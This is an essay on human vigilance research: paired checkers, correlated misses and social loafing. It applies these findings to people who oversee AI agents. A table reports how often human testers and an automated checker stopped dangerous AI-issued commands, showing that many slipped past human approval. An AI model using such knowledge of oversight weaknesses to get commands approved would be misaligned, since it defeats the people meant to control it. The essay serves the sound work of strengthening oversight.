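Handing a task back to a person works only if the person can do it, as was the case with gauges. A company that automated a decision because people made it too slowly or too badly will get worse results for a while if it hands the decision back. Doing so may still be worthwhile at a quiet time or in a simulator, to maintain the operator's skills.

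Just giving people more to do seems less useful. Bergum and Lehr added false signals to the lamp task, including sounds that trainees had to switch off, but the three measures they found most effective were rest, supervision and having two people watch together.

### A second checker

In one of Bergum and Lehr's experiments, some trainees watched in pairs and could talk about the signals. Their joint detection stayed high for 90 minutes, while detection by people watching alone fell. Other pairs could talk about anything except the signals, and each person was scored separately. Their detection declined much as it did for people watching alone.

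Having company was therefore not enough to prevent the decline. The first kind of pair may have done better mainly because each signal had two chances to be noticed. If two people each catch 60% of faults and their misses are unrelated, together they catch 84%.

People's misses are often related. In two later experiments, the detection rates of people in the same booth were strongly correlated (0.71 and 0.77), so good watchers tended to sit together, as did poor ones. Suppose two people catch 90% of faults and two catch 50%. If the two strong watchers work together and the two weak ones work together, and misses are otherwise unrelated, the pairs catch 99% and 75%, an average of 87%. If each strong watcher works with a weak one, both pairs catch 95%. The problem can be much worse when everyone has the same reason to miss a fault, as with the 12 radiographers who kept passing a screen that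 read "OUT".

A second checker may also make the first one less careful through social loafing, the tendency to put less effort into shared work than into work done alone. Bergum and Lehr's separately scored pairs showed no sign of it, but they had little opportunity to leave the watching to each other.

Loafing would have to be severe to make two independent checkers worse than one. If one person working alone catches 80% of faults, each member of a pair could drop to catching about 55% before the pair together caught fewer than 80%. Smaller losses of effort, combined with shared blind spots, could also make the pair worse than one person. This is a reason to hide the first checker's answer from the second and to record each person's performance separately.

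The main drawback of a second check is the extra labour. In the mammography study that counted second readers' extra detections, the second readers read about 1,200 mammograms for each additional cancer they found. There is weaker evidence that double-checking medicines is worth nurses' time.

### Remedies for people who oversee AI systems

Mitchell and colleagues recommend most of these remedies for people who oversee AI agents, but don't test them. Experiments with AI overseers have tried a few of the remedies, often for another purpose.

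| Remedy | Use with AI overseers | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Breaks, rotation and shifts | Proposed by Mitchell and colleagues | None reported |
| Planted faults | Used by Anthropic to measure detection; proposed as a routine check | Testers rejected 13.6% of dangerous commands |
| Feedback | Given between rounds by Dissanayake and colleagues | Silent defects fixed rose from 28% to 51%, partly through practice |
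| Doing the work without AI | Proposed as regular practice | None reported |
| Second human reviewer | Proposed for consequential actions | None reported |
| Automated second checker | Compared with human approval by Anthropic | Stopped 89.0% alone and 89.6% with people |

Breaks alone would probably help little in Anthropic's approval task, because testers approved most dangerous commands even early in a session. Making approval requests easier to understand and less frequent seems more promising, because it addresses causes of careless approval other than tiredness.

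Mitchell and colleagues suggest that a missed planted error could trigger a break, a change of task or retraining. But one miss is weak evidence that someone is tired. Suppose an overseer misses 20% of planted errors when alert and 40% when tired, and is tired a quarter of the time. After one miss, the chance that she is tired rises only from 25% to 40%. A break causes little disruption, so it might be justified anyway, but retraining should depend on a longer record.

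They also propose watching for signs of inattention, such as shorter reviews with no change in the approval rate, or a falling rate of disagreement. They acknowledge that this is workplace surveillance, and an employer could use the data to judge performance rather than to support oversight. Overseers who know that the company measures review time can leave a request open longer without reading it.

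The signs can also be misleading. An alarm based on speed and disagreement would have flagged the English mammogram readers as failing, although their detection of cancers did not fall significantly. Planted errors measure detection more directly, so they are useful for checking whether the more easily measured signs track detection in a particular job.
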